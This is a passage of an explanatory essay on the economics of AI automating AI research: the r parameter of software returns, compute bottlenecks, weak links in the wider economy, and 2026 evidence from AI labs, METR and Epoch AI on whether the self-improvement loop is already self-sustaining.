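A ceiling of 1,000 stops the level from becoming infinite at year 100 but delays reaching level 4 by only about a month. With a ceiling of 10, the advance still arrives about nine years earlier than forecast. The advance arrives later than forecast only when the ceiling is barely above the level it requires.

Landauer's and Lloyd's limits are like the ceiling of 1,000 for almost any technology people are now trying to build. The CMOS limit could matter for some of them. Chips ten times as efficient as the H100 would still be well below it, but an invention that needs chips 150 times as efficient may have to wait for a new kind of chip.

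## Can AI that does research strengthen the feedback?

Until the 1960s, better technology led to more people, who came up with more ideas. AI that does research could restore this feedback, because a company can run more copies of a program as soon as it has the computing power.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

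That word is too strong, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or some other input may run short. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor, each machine works twice as fast as the one before, and each design problem is three times as hard as the last. The second machine then needs 18 months and the third needs 27, so progress slows even though every machine builds a better one.

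### How much does more research improve the software?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce the argument to one number, r. They imagine that AI can do all the research on AI software, meaning everything except the chips, and that the supply of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. r is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

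If research effort is proportional to the level of the software, and nobody duplicates anyone else's work, the rest is arithmetic. One doubling of efficiency takes 1/r doublings of total research, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But twice as many researchers are now doing it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

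| r | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Gain in efficiency after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 21-fold | about 110-fold |
| 1 | the same | 64-fold | about 4,100-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 590-fold | infinite at 9.2 months |

So progress fades if r is below 1 and explodes if r is above 1. Since r equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the knowledge exponent, r is above 1 whenever φ is above 0. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for a fixed number of human researchers, who would need a φ above 1. The φ of 0.81 for computer chips corresponds to an r of about 5, and the φ of −2 for the American economy to an r of one third.

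Progress can also be very fast without exploding. With r at 0.8, efficiency still improves about 110-fold in the first year. Most of that comes from the assumed starting speed of one doubling a month. Eth and Davidson chose that speed mainly for illustration, guessing that the large number of automated researchers would shorten the doubling time from about six months. An advance could therefore arrive well ahead of a trend-based forecast even if r is below 1, as long as automation increases research effort enough at the start.

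### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated research, so the estimates come from human research. Each estimate is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), for example, each year the computing power needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of 2.5 and research staff grows by a factor of 2.4. As continuously compounded rates, these give a ratio of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

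Tadepalli compares this with one earlier result from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, two from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and one from Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Source | Evidence | r | Range | Time per doubling at the central estimate, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | none given | 1–4 | – |
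| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 times |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 times |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 times |

All but one of the ranges include 1, so the evidence doesn't establish whether the value for AI software is above or below 1. The rows also aren't independent. In a forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden write that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates.

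The biggest unknown is how fast software efficiency is improving. Tadepalli pools four estimates that run from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest comes from a team led by Hans Gundlach, which retrained old AI models with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more as models get larger. With the lowest estimate alone, r would be about 0.1.

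This matters because the scenario assumes that nobody gets more chips. If new algorithms mostly help people who are also scaling up, software progress could stall once computing power stops growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have ever more chips, and that with a fixed supply they would have looked for different algorithms.

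Headcounts also understate research effort because they leave out the work that AI already does. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this use of AI adds much to research effort, estimates that divide recent progress by growth in human staff alone are too high.

### Can many copies replace better researchers?

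If we measure research effort as a single number, enough mediocre researchers always equal one excellent researcher. Tadepalli doesn't believe this is true of AI research. He thinks no number of first-year students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. AI can take on a larger share of research tasks, and it can do more work per chip on the tasks it already handles. If AI only does more work per chip, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If it only takes on more tasks, a fixed supply of computing power has to cover all of them. Progress accelerates without end only if both returns are above 1.

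To estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50 percent success, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every 131 days after 2023. If AI research contains the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's test, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people. At the low end of his range for that mix, the share would be 30 percent. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, so the true share for research could well be lower.

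He finds a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. When he draws all the inputs at random from their ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are only meant to span the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

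The model leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle.

### What if research runs short of computing power?

Testing a new idea in AI research usually requires training a model. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers could end up waiting for the same chips.

How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily careful thought can replace experiments. If thinking becomes free and unlimited while computing power stays fixed, and computing had a share s of research costs at the start, research effort can rise by at most a factor of

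(1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ)), for σ below 1.

With computing at half of the costs, the limits are as follows.

| σ | Largest possible rise in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

If σ is below 1, a software-only explosion is very unlikely. It would require φ to be above 1, and in that case human researchers could have set it off without AI. But a σ of 0.8 or 0.9 would still allow an enormous temporary burst.

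Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the firms changed their mix of staff and computing as wages and chip prices changed. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that thought can easily replace computing. Their second gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

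The two models make different assumptions about what researchers need. Computing power got much cheaper and firms bought far more of it per employee, so it seems to substitute easily for researchers' labor. But the largest AI models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so experiments close to that size became more expensive. If those are the experiments that matter, firms spent more on them even as their price rose, presumably because they couldn't do without them.

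The data aren't good enough to show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu say that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

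In reply to the bottleneck objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. This is true if researchers can test their ideas on models of a fixed ability, which take less computing every year. But if a useful test always needs, say, a hundredth of the computing used for the latest model, a fixed number of chips can run only the same number of tests, however good the algorithms get. So whether the reply succeeds depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Automated researchers might get better at making those predictions, or at choosing which experiments to run.

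Training each new generation of AI can also take months. Eth and Davidson think more efficient methods could shorten training too, but they accept that both obstacles would slow progress.

### Weak links in the rest of the economy

AI research could speed up without the whole economy speeding up, because some tasks can hold back the others. Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he gives an example: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

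Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the formula above to the economy, with s now the share of costs that AI leaves untouched. Software is about 2 percent of American output. If AI supplied unlimited software for free, total output would rise by only 2 percent with σ at 0.5. If AI did the same for all paid cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by about 19 percent with σ at 0.3, their preferred value, and would more than triple with σ at 0.75.

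Jones and Tonetti's full model also lets automation speed up the search for new ideas. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every task. We can't tell from history whether they will, so Jones and Tonetti try several assumptions.

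The historical part of the paper is also shaky. The paper used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step it calls "heroic". It calculates that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT's answers imply, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

Some critics think Jones and Tonetti expect automation too late. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), much of the disagreement comes from how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Both sides can accept the same equations and still make forecasts that differ by decades, because a weak link stops limiting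 growth as soon as AI can do that task too.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and his colleagues tested whether AI's help is already enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale.

Judging from past models, raising the index by one point takes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have been tripling every year, so r is taken to be 1. One more point therefore requires about 15 percent more research, and the loop sustains itself only if a model one point better makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

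Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about ten times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a wider METR survey estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be at most 4 percent per point. But the threshold depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the fourfold estimate would just exceed it. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase, because each extra point probably helps researchers more than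 it used to.

So the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but how far it falls short is uncertain. Two of the paper's nine authors write in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is compatible with Tadepalli's 49 percent, since he asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued, not whether it does now.

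In practice, better AI also leads to more chips, because it brings in revenue and investment that pay for them. The world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Progress could therefore accelerate before software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. This second loop is slower because it depends on factories, power supplies and local politics. Opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

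### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies published much more about this in 2026 than before, but most of the figures are their own and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic sorted its AI research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used Claude models to rate how far each was automated. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings.

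Several other figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and from OpenAI. The amounts in the table are read off an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Willison (2026) guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
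| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| AI spending by the median OpenAI researcher | Near $0 a day in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

None of these directly measures faster progress. Engineers can merge more lines of code without the code being more useful, and OpenAI's spending shows how much AI its researchers use rather than how much they gain from it.

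Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This is consistent with the 26 percent figure. Even if Claude's share of the work took no staff time and people moved to the other 74 percent, they would get through the same mix of tasks only 1.35 times as fast.

AI may also be finding mainly the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. By this analogy, AI speeds up research until the easy improvements run out, after which progress depends on people again, or on more capable AI.

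METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. By the time of the test, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that each further 1 percent improvement had taken people roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, but they made only small gains. People had already found most of the easy improvements in this contest, so the agents might have done better on a less polished program. But a self-sustaining feedback loop would have to keep working after the easy improvements were gone.

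If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, new models should eventually improve faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. In September 2026 it estimated the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so there has been no second speed-up.

The line can stay steady even if AI is contributing. With r near 1, research effort has to keep multiplying just to hold the pace, as it did for computer chips, and AI may now be helping to keep the line straight. Research also takes months to reach a released model, so little of the work Claude led in August 2026 can have affected September's scores.
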